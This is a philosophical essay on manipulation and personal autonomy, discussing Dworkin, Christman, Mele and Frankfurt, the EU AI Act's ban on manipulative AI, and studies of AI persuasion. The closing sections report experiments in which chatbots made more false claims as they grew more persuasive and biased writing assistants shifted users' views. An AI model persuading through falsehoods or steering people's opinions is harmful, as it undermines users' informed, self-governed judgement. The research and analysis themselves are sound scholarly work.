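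Klenk's definition of manipulation is the most clearly independent of autonomy. Klenk denies that the two concepts are connected but explains why manipulation so often damages autonomy. A method chosen only for its effectiveness is less likely to help the other person understand her situation and govern her own affairs. Dworkin likewise needs manipulation to explain the loss of autonomy. The definition also extends easily to approval, since we can ask whether an influence reveals someone's reasons for being glad to have a desire as well as her reasons for acting on it.

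But the first condition covers too much. Suppose a barrister makes an excellent argument to a judge only because nothing else will move him, and would have used tears if they had worked. By the first condition she manipulates him, and Klenk seems willing to accept this, since he thinks we could manipulate even Mr Spock, who responds only to written proofs. Whatever we call it, the judge's conclusion is as much his own as if an earnest barrister had made the same argument, because her indifference does not affect his reasoning. If manipulation includes cases like this, an approval produced by manipulation can still be the person's own, and Dworkin's condition would exclude far too much.

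### Selecting the truth

The dealer's method combines honest statements with good reasoning, yet it still seems objectionable. It is a form of rational manipulation, in which someone selects true evidence so that only one conclusion looks supported. Suppose ten of his customers took up the cello at fifty and seven gave up within a year. He tells Ruth about the other three. Having heard of three successes and no failures, she sensibly concludes that late beginners tend to persist. If she knew that he mentioned only successes, she could learn almost nothing about her chances from the three stories, because she would have heard them whether seven people had given up or seventy.

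The definitions disagree about the dealer because Ruth lacks one crucial fact, the rule by which he chooses his stories. He doesn't bypass her reason, which works as well as anyone's could on that evidence, and he doesn't pressure her. The trickery definition covers him if she ends up with a false belief about her chances. But if Ruth is unusually stubborn and bound to succeed, her conclusion that *she* will persist is true. A defender of the definition would then have to say that her evidence, or the direction of her attention, fell short of a norm. The politician, by contrast, is insincere, but her arguments are sound and would be no weaker if the voters learned how she picked them.

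The hidden-influence account explains the dealer's case best. Every speaker has to select what to say, and selection is harmless when the audience knows the rule behind it. A barrister leaves out whatever hurts her client, and the jury expects this and waits for the other side. Susser and colleagues discuss a real borderline case, in which Minnesota told its citizens that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes, hoping the rest would comply. The statement was true, but Susser and colleagues consider the tactic plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because its purpose may have been hidden.

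The dealer can't defend himself by saying that he couldn't tell Ruth about everybody, because having to leave something out does not entitle him to leave out whatever would put her off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes in how options appear that steer people without removing any option. Passengers on a packed subway train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

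We can identify manipulation through selective evidence without a theory of autonomy. We can ask whether someone chose the evidence by a rule the listener didn't know, and whether knowing the rule would have changed what the evidence showed. The same questions apply to a person's approval of her own traits. If an old friend reminds Ruth of every time she regretted playing safe but never of the times caution served her well, Ruth may come to admire her own impulsiveness because of memories that are all true. Dworkin's list already includes withholding relevant information, and hiding the rule of selection is a good example of that.

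### Could Dworkin do without a definition?

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that none of the usual features, such as deceptiveness or pressure, is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen (2025) agrees. He thinks that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism, and that influences resemble the clearest cases to varying degrees. He counts much everyday tact as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation easier. He therefore denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

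Sophie Gibert (2023) argues for a "Reductive View", on which manipulation is not wrong in itself. When it is wrong, that is because it infringes some other right. The aunt's story would be wrong because Ruth has a right that her aunt not lie to her, and calling it "manipulation" would add nothing to the complaint. Gibert concludes that we can answer the important moral questions without defining manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has to find an infringed right behind every wrongful case and have independent grounds for believing in that right. This looks difficult in the case of the friend who wanted a duet partner, because nobody has a right to a friend's steady warmth. If we said that Ruth had a right to form her own view of herself, we would be appealing to autonomy again.

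Even if Gibert is right, Dworkin needs to detect something other than wrongness. People can influence what others approve of without wronging anyone, as when a kind uncle flatters a timid nephew into liking the ambitions he already has. The nephew may have no complaint, but we can still ask whether he or his uncle is responsible for the new attitude.

Anne Barnhill more usefully suggests that in practical ethics we should identify the specific feature that makes people call an influence manipulative, and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Dworkin can do this. The features that matter to him are those that put someone else in charge of what a person approves of. He can point out that the hypnotist bypassed Ruth's deliberation, that her pride rested on a false belief, and that the dealer kept his rule of selection to himself. We can establish each of these without knowing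 whether Ruth is autonomous, so we avoid circularity in these cases. The friend's alternating warmth and coldness is harder to handle, because explaining what is wrong with it requires a view about which feelings are fitting, and a wholly content-neutral theory does not supply one.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act offers a working legal definition that now applies to systems that talk to millions of people. Article 5(1)(a), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It prohibits these techniques only if they materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

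The EU AI Act doesn't define "manipulative". The February 2025 draft of the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives the circular definition explicitly, describing manipulative techniques as those that influence people's behaviour "in a manner that undermines their individual autonomy and free choices".

That is less of a problem for a regulator than for a philosopher, because the European Commission's guidelines also give signs that an inspector could look for. Manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's circumstances. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice. The guidelines also cite a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate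 information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision, so the dealer's way of selecting true stories could count as deceptive.

The Act differs from Susser and colleagues on whether people must be unaware of the influence. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, extends the ban to techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist", so an overt guilt trip by a chatbot could qualify.

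The European Commission reads "purposefully" as covering manipulation that no human intended, although the word suggests otherwise. A system may pick up manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers earns it higher ratings. However, the ban does not apply if the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent any significant harm that was reasonably likely. This resembles Klenk's view more than Noggle's, because much depends on whether anyone took care. It also deals with a puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps whichever holds people's attention. The algorithm has no human-like intentions, but its designers can still be careless about how it holds attention.

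In the guidelines, influence on what people think and value matters only as a step towards distorted behaviour and significant harm, which may be physical, psychological or financial. Subliminal techniques may affect a person's "value- and opinion-formation", and an impaired ability to decide can include impaired formation of beliefs. One example is a companion app that works on its users' feelings, dispositions and opinions until they depend on it emotionally. But a chatbot that covertly taught Ruth to despise her own caution would not break this rule if she went on living exactly as before, or if she made a decision she would have made anyway. Susser and colleagues, by contrast, think a person can be manipulated into doing what she would have done anyway.

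A narrow reading of the EU's bans does not show that the EU is indifferent to people's values. Companies that breach the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the European Commission gives the size of the fines as a reason to interpret the bans narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the Court of Justice has the final word.

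The ban also presupposes an idea of legitimate influence. The guidelines exclude "lawful persuasion" from it, which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as operating within the bounds of transparency and respect for individual autonomy. Recital 29 protects "common and legitimate commercial practices" that comply with the law. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that personalised advertising is also acceptable, provided it uses no techniques that "subvert individual autonomy or exploit vulnerabilities". Like Dworkin, the Commission relies on the word "subvert" where a rule would be most useful.

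According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) describes new rules on systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, where "manipulate" means altering a picture rather than steering a person.

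Suppose the dealer retires and his shop installs an AI sales assistant, which spends a year telling Ruth true, carefully chosen stories. An inspector might well find that the assistant misled Ruth, and that she would not otherwise have bought a cello. The inspector would then have to look for significant harm, and would probably find only that Ruth had bought a moderately expensive instrument and was delighted with herself for wanting it.

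## Can the test rest on an endorsement's history, or on what the person would accept?

Ruth's delight might satisfy the inspector, but the delight may not be her own. One way to find out would be to tell her everything the shop's assistant did and ask whether she still wants to be a cellist. John Christman based a theory of autonomy on this kind of question. According to Alfred Mele's rival theory, her answer can be useless as evidence, because whoever gave her the desire may also have given her the standards by which she judges how she got it.

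Both wanted a test that would settle new cases, whereas Dworkin had offered a list ending in "and so on". Hyun's *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (1999) stayed closer to Dworkin by defining authentic values as those whose causal history is free of coercion and manipulation. Anyone who uses that definition still has to say what manipulation is.

### Would she have resisted the process?

Christman began, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), from the fact that nobody is self-made. He therefore looked at how a person stands towards the causes of her values. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

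1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not arise (or would not have arisen) under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The words "would not have" matter because few people watch their desires form. Joan never monitored her growing interest in music, but if she had, she would have noticed some concerts, a borrowed cello and a lot of worry about money, and carried on. If Ruth had woken on Monday night to find a stranger murmuring to her about cellos, she would have resisted. The test also handles her aunt's lie, and probably the dealer's stories, without a definition of manipulation, because Ruth would have resisted if she had seen what they were doing. The test applies to approval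 as readily as to desire, because we can also ask how she came to approve.

The result depends largely on when Ruth answers. On Monday evening, the hypnotist has not yet changed her outlook. If the test uses her resistance at that point, nothing he does to her afterwards can change the result. But this lets her earlier view settle the matter permanently, and people sometimes have good reason to reject their earlier views.

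Clara's father made her do algebra before breakfast and mocked her when she cried. She fought him for years. At forty she is a mathematician who loves her work, and she still thinks her father was a bully. She fails Christman's first condition because she resisted the process, yet her love of mathematics seems as much her own as anything could be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such cases, in which someone endorses a desire but not how it was forced on her, among the difficulties for Christman's 1991 theory.

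Mele found a different fault. He imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience. She later learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and judges it best to get rid of the craving, but can't. As Weimer (2009) explains in *Beyond History*, Christman's original theory holds that a desire that passes the test on its development stays autonomous for good. Alice never resisted the development of her craving, so on that theory it would still count as autonomous.

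### Would she disown the result?

In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman conceded that he had focused too narrowly on desires. He later asked whether the person would accept the resulting trait, rather than the process that produced it. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he says he might think his upbringing too restrictive and still accept how he turned out, because it was not so restrictive that he wants to reject the result. Clara passes this version of the test. Christman contrasts his own case with that of a revolutionary whose devotion to the cause began when someone kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disown the devotion on learning how it began, her autonomy is in question even while she remains ignorant and devoted.

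His book *The Politics of Persons* (2009) gives the mature version, which Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes. It concerns a person's "basic organizing values and commitments", and Christman offers the conditions as jointly sufficient for autonomy with respect to one of these:

1. She can effectively form intentions on the basis of the value, which takes social, bodily, emotional and cognitive skills.
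2. She has the general capacity to reflect critically on the value and on the other basic things that motivate her.
3. Suppose she did reflect on it critically, over time and in varied conditions, in the light of the history that produced it.
4. She would not then be alienated from it. Being alienated means feeling and judging that the value cannot belong to an acceptable story of her life, given her lasting sense of who she is.
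5. No distorting factor would constrain this reflection.

The history need not be complete. It has to be "minimally adequate", which means consistent with the accepted evidence and with known causes.

Christman describes alienation from a trait as including feeling constrained by it and wanting to repudiate it. Not being alienated therefore falls between the two meanings of identification. For example, Ruth can think it petty to enjoy outplaying her sister without wanting to repudiate the enjoyment.

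Quante raises a dilemma for Christman's non-alienation condition. If only deep alienation counts, the sort that leaves someone unable to present a minimally settled self to other people, hardly anyone fails. If milder discomfort counts too, the condition is about as demanding as the one it replaced. The line between the two is certainly unclear, but that matters less when we are testing an approval. A person who approves of her desire has already gone beyond non-alienation, so we only need to know whether she would still approve if she learned where her approval came from.

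In Christman's best-known example, as Rodríguez Apólito recounts it, a woman who was abused as a child enjoys playing the piano but has forgotten that her abuser taught her. To apply the test, we leave her competence and enjoyment as they are and add the missing fact. Christman supposes that she would then feel acutely alienated from her playing. So she is not autonomous with respect to it now, even while she plays happily and does not remember who taught her. If she did remember, and rejected everything she had acquired from her time with her abuser, the rejection would be autonomous as long as she was not in an uncontrollable rage and held to it over time.

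Another woman with the same past might decide that he had already taken enough from her and refuse to give up the piano too. She would be autonomous with respect to the same skill. Christman accepts this kind of result because he wants autonomy to depend on the person's own view of her history.

The example shows that his test and Dworkin's condition don't detect quite the same thing. When Ruth learns that her grandmother never played the cello, she loses her reason for being proud. The pianist loses no reason for enjoying Schubert when she remembers her teacher, but the memory spoils the piano for her, much as a coat might become unwearable once its owner learned that it had belonged to a murderer. Her reaction is poor evidence that anyone else has controlled her enjoyment.

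### When someone has engineered the standards

The more serious problem is that the test can also pass someone it should fail. Weimer points out that a person's present psychology determines how she would respond to her history, so a manipulator who controls that psychology can control the result.

One crude way to do this is to order Ruth to keep her endorsement whatever she learns, as the hypnotist did in an earlier version of the story. Christman could plausibly call such an order a distorting factor. Suppose the hypnotist instead alters her standards for how people ought to change. Along with the wish and the gladness, he gives her the view that slow deliberation is for the timid and that the best things in life arrive unasked. On Wednesday he shows her his notes. Ruth thinks about them for months, in good moods and bad, sober and rested, and concludes that what he did was the kindest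 thing anyone ever did for her. She can give her reasons fluently, and she seems to satisfy all five conditions.

Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, gives an example without a hypnotist. Meredith's partner, a much older man, mentions that he would find her more attractive with larger breasts, and after reflecting she decides to have surgery. If she learned that her wish came from patriarchal norms of beauty, she might well feel alienated from it. But a thorough upbringing in those norms could also have taught her that girls ought to be brought up this way, and then she would endorse the history along with the wish. Paul Benson raised this objection in 1991.

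Christman requires an adequate account of the person's history, but Ruth can give one because she has the hypnotist's own notes. He also requires the person's reaction to hold up in varied conditions. This screens out passing moods, but an implanted standard can be as steady as any other. He relies most on excluding distorting factors, including torture, intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, and an education that severely limits a person's opportunities to ask questions. He says that all of these guarantee a particular result. Excluding distorting factors is also how he stops the regress, since an undistorted reflection needs no further reflection to certify it.

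The standard the hypnotist gave Ruth more or less guarantees the result, but so does any firm standard. Joan hates being lied to, so she would be certain to disown a passion that she owed to a fraud. To exclude Ruth's standard and keep Joan's, Christman has to say that Ruth's came from manipulation, but Killmister notes that he doesn't explain what counts as manipulation. The problem of Dworkin's unfinished list then recurs for the standards a person uses to assess herself. Rodríguez Apólito adds that Christman's safeguards protect a person at the time she assesses herself. The hypnotist finished on Monday, so nobody is interfering with Ruth when she assesses herself on Wednesday.

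Killmister nevertheless defends Christman. If a woman's upbringing has only partly indoctrinated her, she can test the suspect norms against everything else she believes. If they survive, they have plausibly become hers. If her upbringing has indoctrinated her completely, critics must either accept that these values now make up her self or look for a "true" self underneath, and most of these critics don't believe in a self that exists before any social influence.

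This is a good reply about childhood, but it doesn't work for Ruth. We don't have to believe in a pre-social self to recognize that last week Ruth was an accountant with her own views about strangers who enter bedrooms. The first half of the reply is also limited, because Ruth can test the cello against her other values only if the hypnotist has left the relevant ones alone. He can undermine the test by changing just those values, without changing her views on taxes or cruelty to animals.

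### Mele's two philosophers

Mele's test, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), does not rely on the victim's opinion. His main example is about two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann loves her work, puts in long hours and has no outside interests. Beth wants a rounded life and limits her hours. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has someone covertly alter Beth's brain. Beth wakes up with Ann's values. She drops her other interests without regret and works as long and as enthusiastically as Ann.

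The women are now psychological twins, as Ruth and Joan were, so a purely structural theory gives the same verdict on both. Christman's test does somewhat better than Weimer suggests, because two women with the same outlook would still be examining different histories, Ann's of years of study and Beth's of an operation. If both hate being tricked, only Beth would object to hers. But if they share an outlook on which nothing matters except philosophy, Beth will be as grateful for the operation as Ann is for her teachers.

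Mele's verdict on Beth depends on what he calls being "compelled*", with an asterisk to mark a technical sense. He applies it to pro-attitudes, a term that covers desires, preferences and values. Someone is compelled* to have such an attitude if:

1. She acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise her values.
2. Because of this bypassing, she is practically unable to shed the attitude.
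3. She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
4. She does not have, and did not have earlier, other attitudes that would support her identifying with it. Attitudes that are themselves unsheddable products of uninvited bypassing don't count as support.

An attitude is practically unsheddable if the person can neither remove nor greatly weaken it, cannot bring about conditions in which she could, and will not find herself in such conditions by luck. Mele illustrates this with a father who is deeply devoted to his children. He might get rid of the devotion if the CIA convinced him that it would destroy their lives unless he did. Since that isn't going to happen, his devotion is practically unsheddable.

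A person can be unable to give up an attitude and still hold it autonomously. Frankfurt's example is Luther, who declared that he could do no other, and whose convictions were surely his own. In Mele's theory, an attitude fails to be autonomous only if the person is stuck with it *because* something bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life.

The clause about arranging the bypassing covers people who bind themselves. Odysseus had his crew keep him on board while the Sirens sang, and being unable to leave did not make him any less in charge of himself. Suppose Beth had gone to the surgeon herself after years of resolving to work harder. The operation would bypass her reasoning just as completely, and she would be just as unable to give up her new devotion to work. But her own reasoning would have led her to the operation, so Mele would not call that devotion compelled*. Dworkin's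 smoker, who arranges for tobacco to nauseate him, is another example.

This exemption should require that nobody else controlled the person's decision to arrange the bypassing. Beth would not meet that requirement if she booked the operation because the dean told her, falsely, that she was about to lose her job. The exemption also covers Alice, who chose her addiction, so Mele's finished theory does not support his own verdict that she has lost control of her craving. Weimer would add that a person must currently be able to recognise when new evidence calls for giving up an attitude, and then be able to give it up. On this view, Luther's convictions were his own only if he could have taken account of reliable evidence that a translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on.

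Under Mele's test, engineering the victim's standards doesn't help the manipulator. The dean could have made Beth admire covert surgery, and she might defend the operation eloquently when she found out. Mele would disregard her defence, because the admiration behind it is another unsheddable product of the same operation. In the passage that Rodríguez Apólito quotes, Mele writes that the origin of a reflective preference "blocks the inference" from having the preference to being autonomous.

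### What Mele's test costs

Killmister thinks the test excludes far too much because, on her reading, Mele treats capacities that small children have not yet developed as bypassed. Children acquire many attitudes in this way that they can never shed, including love for their parents, respect for other people's needs, and the respect for evidence and reasons without which nobody can reflect. Adults usually endorse these attitudes, but an adult who endorses her respect for evidence relies on that same respect when she does so. Her endorsement therefore doesn't exempt it under Mele's fourth clause, which doesn't let a compelled* attitude count in its own support.

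Rodríguez Apólito reads Mele more generously, as holding that ordinary upbringing bypasses nothing because there is nothing yet to bypass. Childhood education would then not count as compulsion*. But Mele also wants to count a child as compelled* if her parents terrify her with pictures of Hell until she cannot question her faith, and she may be just as young. The frightened child's case is different because her fear goes on to block her capacities as they develop, whereas respect for evidence helps develop them. That seems the right distinction, but it is Dworkin's contrast between subverting and improving reflection, which Mele's test was supposed to make unnecessary.

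The test also excludes too little. If the hypnotist gives Ruth a gladness that she could talk herself out of in a month, she can shed it, so she isn't compelled*, even though he has decided what she approves of for that month. Her aunt's story doesn't compel* her either, because she can change her mind as soon as she hears the truth. Mele deals with false beliefs separately, by requiring that an autonomous person's beliefs let her deliberate in an informed way, but this requirement again treats honest mistakes like lies.

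A manipulator who knows his victim well can also use the fourth clause. Ruth's own regret at having done so little outside the office supports identifying with a wish to play the cello. If the hypnotist chose the cello for that reason, Mele's definition does not count her as compelled*, even though she can't shed the wish and never asked for it. Perhaps she is better off than Beth, since she can at least judge the implant by values that nobody implanted. But her regret gives her a reason to welcome the wish without showing that she has welcomed it.

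### Frankfurt's denial that history matters

Frankfurt would say that Mele has set himself an unnecessary problem. If Beth wants to be moved by her love of philosophy, how she came to want this doesn't affect her standing. Talbert (2009) reports in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that Frankfurt insisted on this even for someone whom others had psychologically manipulated by the most invasive procedures possible. On his view, Beth is responsible for what she does as long as she has the right higher-order attitudes towards the desires that move her.

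Talbert agrees with the conclusion but defends it without the hierarchy of desires. He takes another of Mele's examples, in which covert manipulation turns a woman (also called Beth) into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, the victim can reasonably resent her, because blame is a reaction to the ill will that people show us, and her ill will is real. The victim doesn't have to find out whether Beth helped to make herself someone who gives so little weight to other people's injuries.

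This is a persuasive account of resentment, but responsibility doesn't settle the question of autonomy here, just as it didn't in the case of Ruth's midnight scales. Even if we agree that the malice is hers, we can still ask who decided that she would be malicious.

Frankfurt's position is more convincing as a warning about how to treat Beth. After the operation she has no other values to live by. If the dean confesses and a surgeon offers to restore her old outlook, she will refuse, and most people would hesitate to operate on her again against her will. Her present wishes evidently still have some claim on us, but that claim can hardly rest on her having governed her own change of values, because she didn't.

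Other philosophers who dislike historical conditions look for a present defect. David Shoemaker suggests that victims of mind control lack the ability to examine and alter their implanted attitudes. Weimer answers that the controller needn't remove this ability. He can make the new values so central to the victim's identity that she uses them to judge everything else and seldom thinks of judging them. Most people treat their deepest values the same way, so examining Beth's present psychology doesn't reveal what is wrong.

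### Influences that depend on ignorance

Approval can have hidden causes other than manipulation. One is what Jon Elster calls sour grapes, after the fable of the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. The person doesn't notice this change happening, yet it may leave her as content as a planned change of character would. Suppose arthritis forces Ruth to stop playing the cello. She might find one day that it has come to seem a rather mournful instrument. Or she might decide to spend her evenings singing in a choir, and work at enjoying it until she does.

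Frankfurt's theory cannot distinguish these cases, since Ruth may be wholehearted in either. Mele's test probably can't either, because sour grapes are often easy to shed. Christman's 2009 version does better if Ruth would be embarrassed to learn the truth, but she might just laugh and say it was lucky.

The philosopher Ben Colburn offers a test that explains the contrast. An influence undermines a person's independence if it works only as long as she doesn't know about it. The fox can't keep believing that the grapes are sour while telling himself that he believes it because they are out of reach. But Ruth knows about the choir plan, because she drew it up, and it still works. The aunt's lie and the dealer's way of choosing his stories also fail the test, and applying it doesn't require a view about which feelings are fitting or which lives are good. The test is close to the hidden-influence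 account of manipulation, but it doesn't require a manipulator, so it can also apply to customs and self-deception.

However, some influences work even when the person knows about them. The shame that Ruth's friend trained into her is one example, and the dean's procedure is another. It would work just as well if he had Beth strapped to a table and explained it to her in detail, so Colburn's test would not reject it. Yet she would be no more the author of her new values than if he had done it secretly. Knowing about an influence protects people only if they can then do something about it.

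### Accepting the desire but not its origin

Clara loves mathematics but deplores how she came to it. Her case is a useful check on all these tests because situations like hers are so common. Many people owe something they value to a parent, school or church they would not wish on anyone else.

Christman's 1991 test fails her, since she resisted the process and would resist it again. His 2009 test passes her, because she has looked at the history and doesn't want to disown the result. She passes Colburn's test too, because knowing for thirty years what her father did has not weakened her interest. Frankfurt would pass her without looking at her childhood.

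If the drilling bypassed her judgement and she could not now stop loving mathematics, Mele's test requires her to have other attitudes that support that love. She very likely has them, such as curiosity and a taste for sound arguments. If her father instilled those by the same methods too, the test counts against her. Dworkin's full formula requires less, because it concerns only how she came to identify with the desire, and she did that as an adult, aware of her father's bullying.

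So the tests that treat Clara best trust her present judgement of her past, which is why the hypnotist can fool them. It would help to combine Christman's question with a restriction drawn from Mele's fourth clause, and ask whether a person can accept the desire, knowing its history, by standards that did not come from the same influence. The hypnotised Ruth fails this test because her enthusiasm for unasked-for change came from the hypnotist on the same night as her desire for the cello.

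The combined test needs care, because no standard is wholly free of other people's influence, and people who grew up in one closed community may have got all their aims and ideals from the same source. The test gives no clear result for them, and it would be similarly hard to apply to someone who had taken both her aims and her ideals from a single adviser, human or artificial. But it requires only that a person have some standards from outside the influence being judged, even if those also came from other people. Clara does, because her father taught her algebra and she got her opinion of bullies from other people.

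## Does AI guidance of people's aims violate the condition?

Suppose Ruth has two free evenings a week and asks a chatbot how to fill them. It suggests the cello, which she had never considered. She borrows one and practises for three months. Her sister tells her bluntly what the next ten years will be like, and Ruth decides she is glad to want this. The aim came from an AI system, but she learned to approve of it through practice and a frank conversation. Dworkin's condition applies to the approval, so she meets it. He thought people judge their motives after acquiring them, and Ruth can judge one that a chatbot suggested as well as one that came from a poster or a parent.

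Some critics of AI worry about where aims originate. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, fears a kind of "autocomplete for life", in which people's guiding priorities come less and less from themselves. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, briefly mention Dworkin's procedural independence and argue that people lose autonomy when a system's outputs drive their decisions in place of personal choice. Dworkin would reject a complaint only about origins, since most people took up their trade or hobby because somebody suggested it. Both works also make the better complaint that a system can control what people get to consider.

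AI guidance of a person's aims, meaning what she wants or plans to do, violates the condition only if it also shapes her approval of those aims in the wrong way. It can do this without mentioning approval. For example, Ruth's approval of playing the cello depends on what she believes about it, the thinking she has done, and how it compares with the other hobbies she knows of. A system could interfere with any of these.

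### False beliefs about the aim

If the chatbot falsely tells Ruth that most people who start at fifty are playing in an orchestra within two years, she may be glad of her new aim largely because of that claim. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how often persuasive AI systems make false claims and whether those claims are what persuade people. They collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which argued for a stance on one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion 8.3 points more than a control condition did, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it 10.6 points more. A month after the first experiment,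 between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, but whatever made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, the estimated effect was 15.9 points and almost 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Persuasiveness depended instead on how many checkable claims a model made.

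This is less reassuring for Ruth than it sounds, because her gladness depends on the claim about orchestras even if a true claim would have moved her just as much, and she is unlikely to notice that it is false. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

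It is harder to say whether such falsehoods amount to deception. A chatbot that gets a fact wrong while trying to answer Ruth's question is more like an aunt who misremembers than an aunt who lies. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict changes of opinion and had it pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Among the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Nobody told these models to lie, but whoever deploys such a system is choosing what people hear by its effect on them and accepting more falsehoods as a result, which is much closer to what the lying aunt does.

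### Weakened reflection

AI systems might also persuade people by giving them too little chance to think. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat a group of 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

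An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, more than anyone can check in a quarter of an hour. But this doesn't show that people had stopped reflecting. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, the listener is responding to what the claims say. The third possibility is that the listener takes the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which would be a poor substitute for judgement. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

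The AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect as the human persuaders did, which is evidence against the idea that speed overwhelms people. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Opinions that people form with little scrutiny tend to fade faster, so if the AI's speed had overwhelmed people, its effect should have faded faster than the humans'.

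Writing assistants provide better evidence of weakened reflection. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). An assistant that favoured one side changed both what people wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a larger study from March 2026, with over 2,500 participants and topics such as the death penalty. People who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of the suggestions. Roughly three-quarters of those who had the assistant's help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

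Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this happens by replaying writing sessions to 19 people and interviewing them about each step. The assistant offered text whenever writers paused for about two seconds, when they might have been working out what to say next. Many writers stopped asking themselves what they thought about the topic and instead asked whether they agreed with the suggestion. One came to trust the assistant so much that, after about four sentences, they accepted suggestions without reading to the end, which is clearly a failure of reflection. The other cases are less clear, because people who consider whether they agree with a suggestion are still reflecting, although on material they didn't choose.

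Warnings have had mixed results. A disclaimer about mistakes did not protect the writers in the March 2026 study. But Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people making medical decisions were less likely to follow incorrect AI suggestions when the researchers emphasised the risk of error. Perhaps such a warning helps most when there is a definite error to find. In the writing study, the assistant might complete "In my view" with the argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A reader looking for mistakes might find none and not notice that the assistant never offers an argument for the other side.

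### Alternatives kept out of view

Suppose the chatbot offers Ruth the cello, the viola and the double bass. She compares them carefully and chooses the cello. Her reasoning is sound, but it never occurs to her to join a choir, which she would have preferred.

Bhat and colleagues found a similar pattern in the logs of 1,291 writing sessions. The odds that a writer would write about a topic were about four times as high if she had seen at least one suggestion on it, and 1.65 times as high even when the researchers counted only the words she had typed herself. One participant planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up accepting suggestions about its harms, because they "weren't wrong". Writers felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they couldn't control which ideas the assistant suggested. Bhat and colleagues note that their analysis is not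 strictly causal, and that they made the assistant opinionated on purpose, so more neutral tools may have weaker effects.

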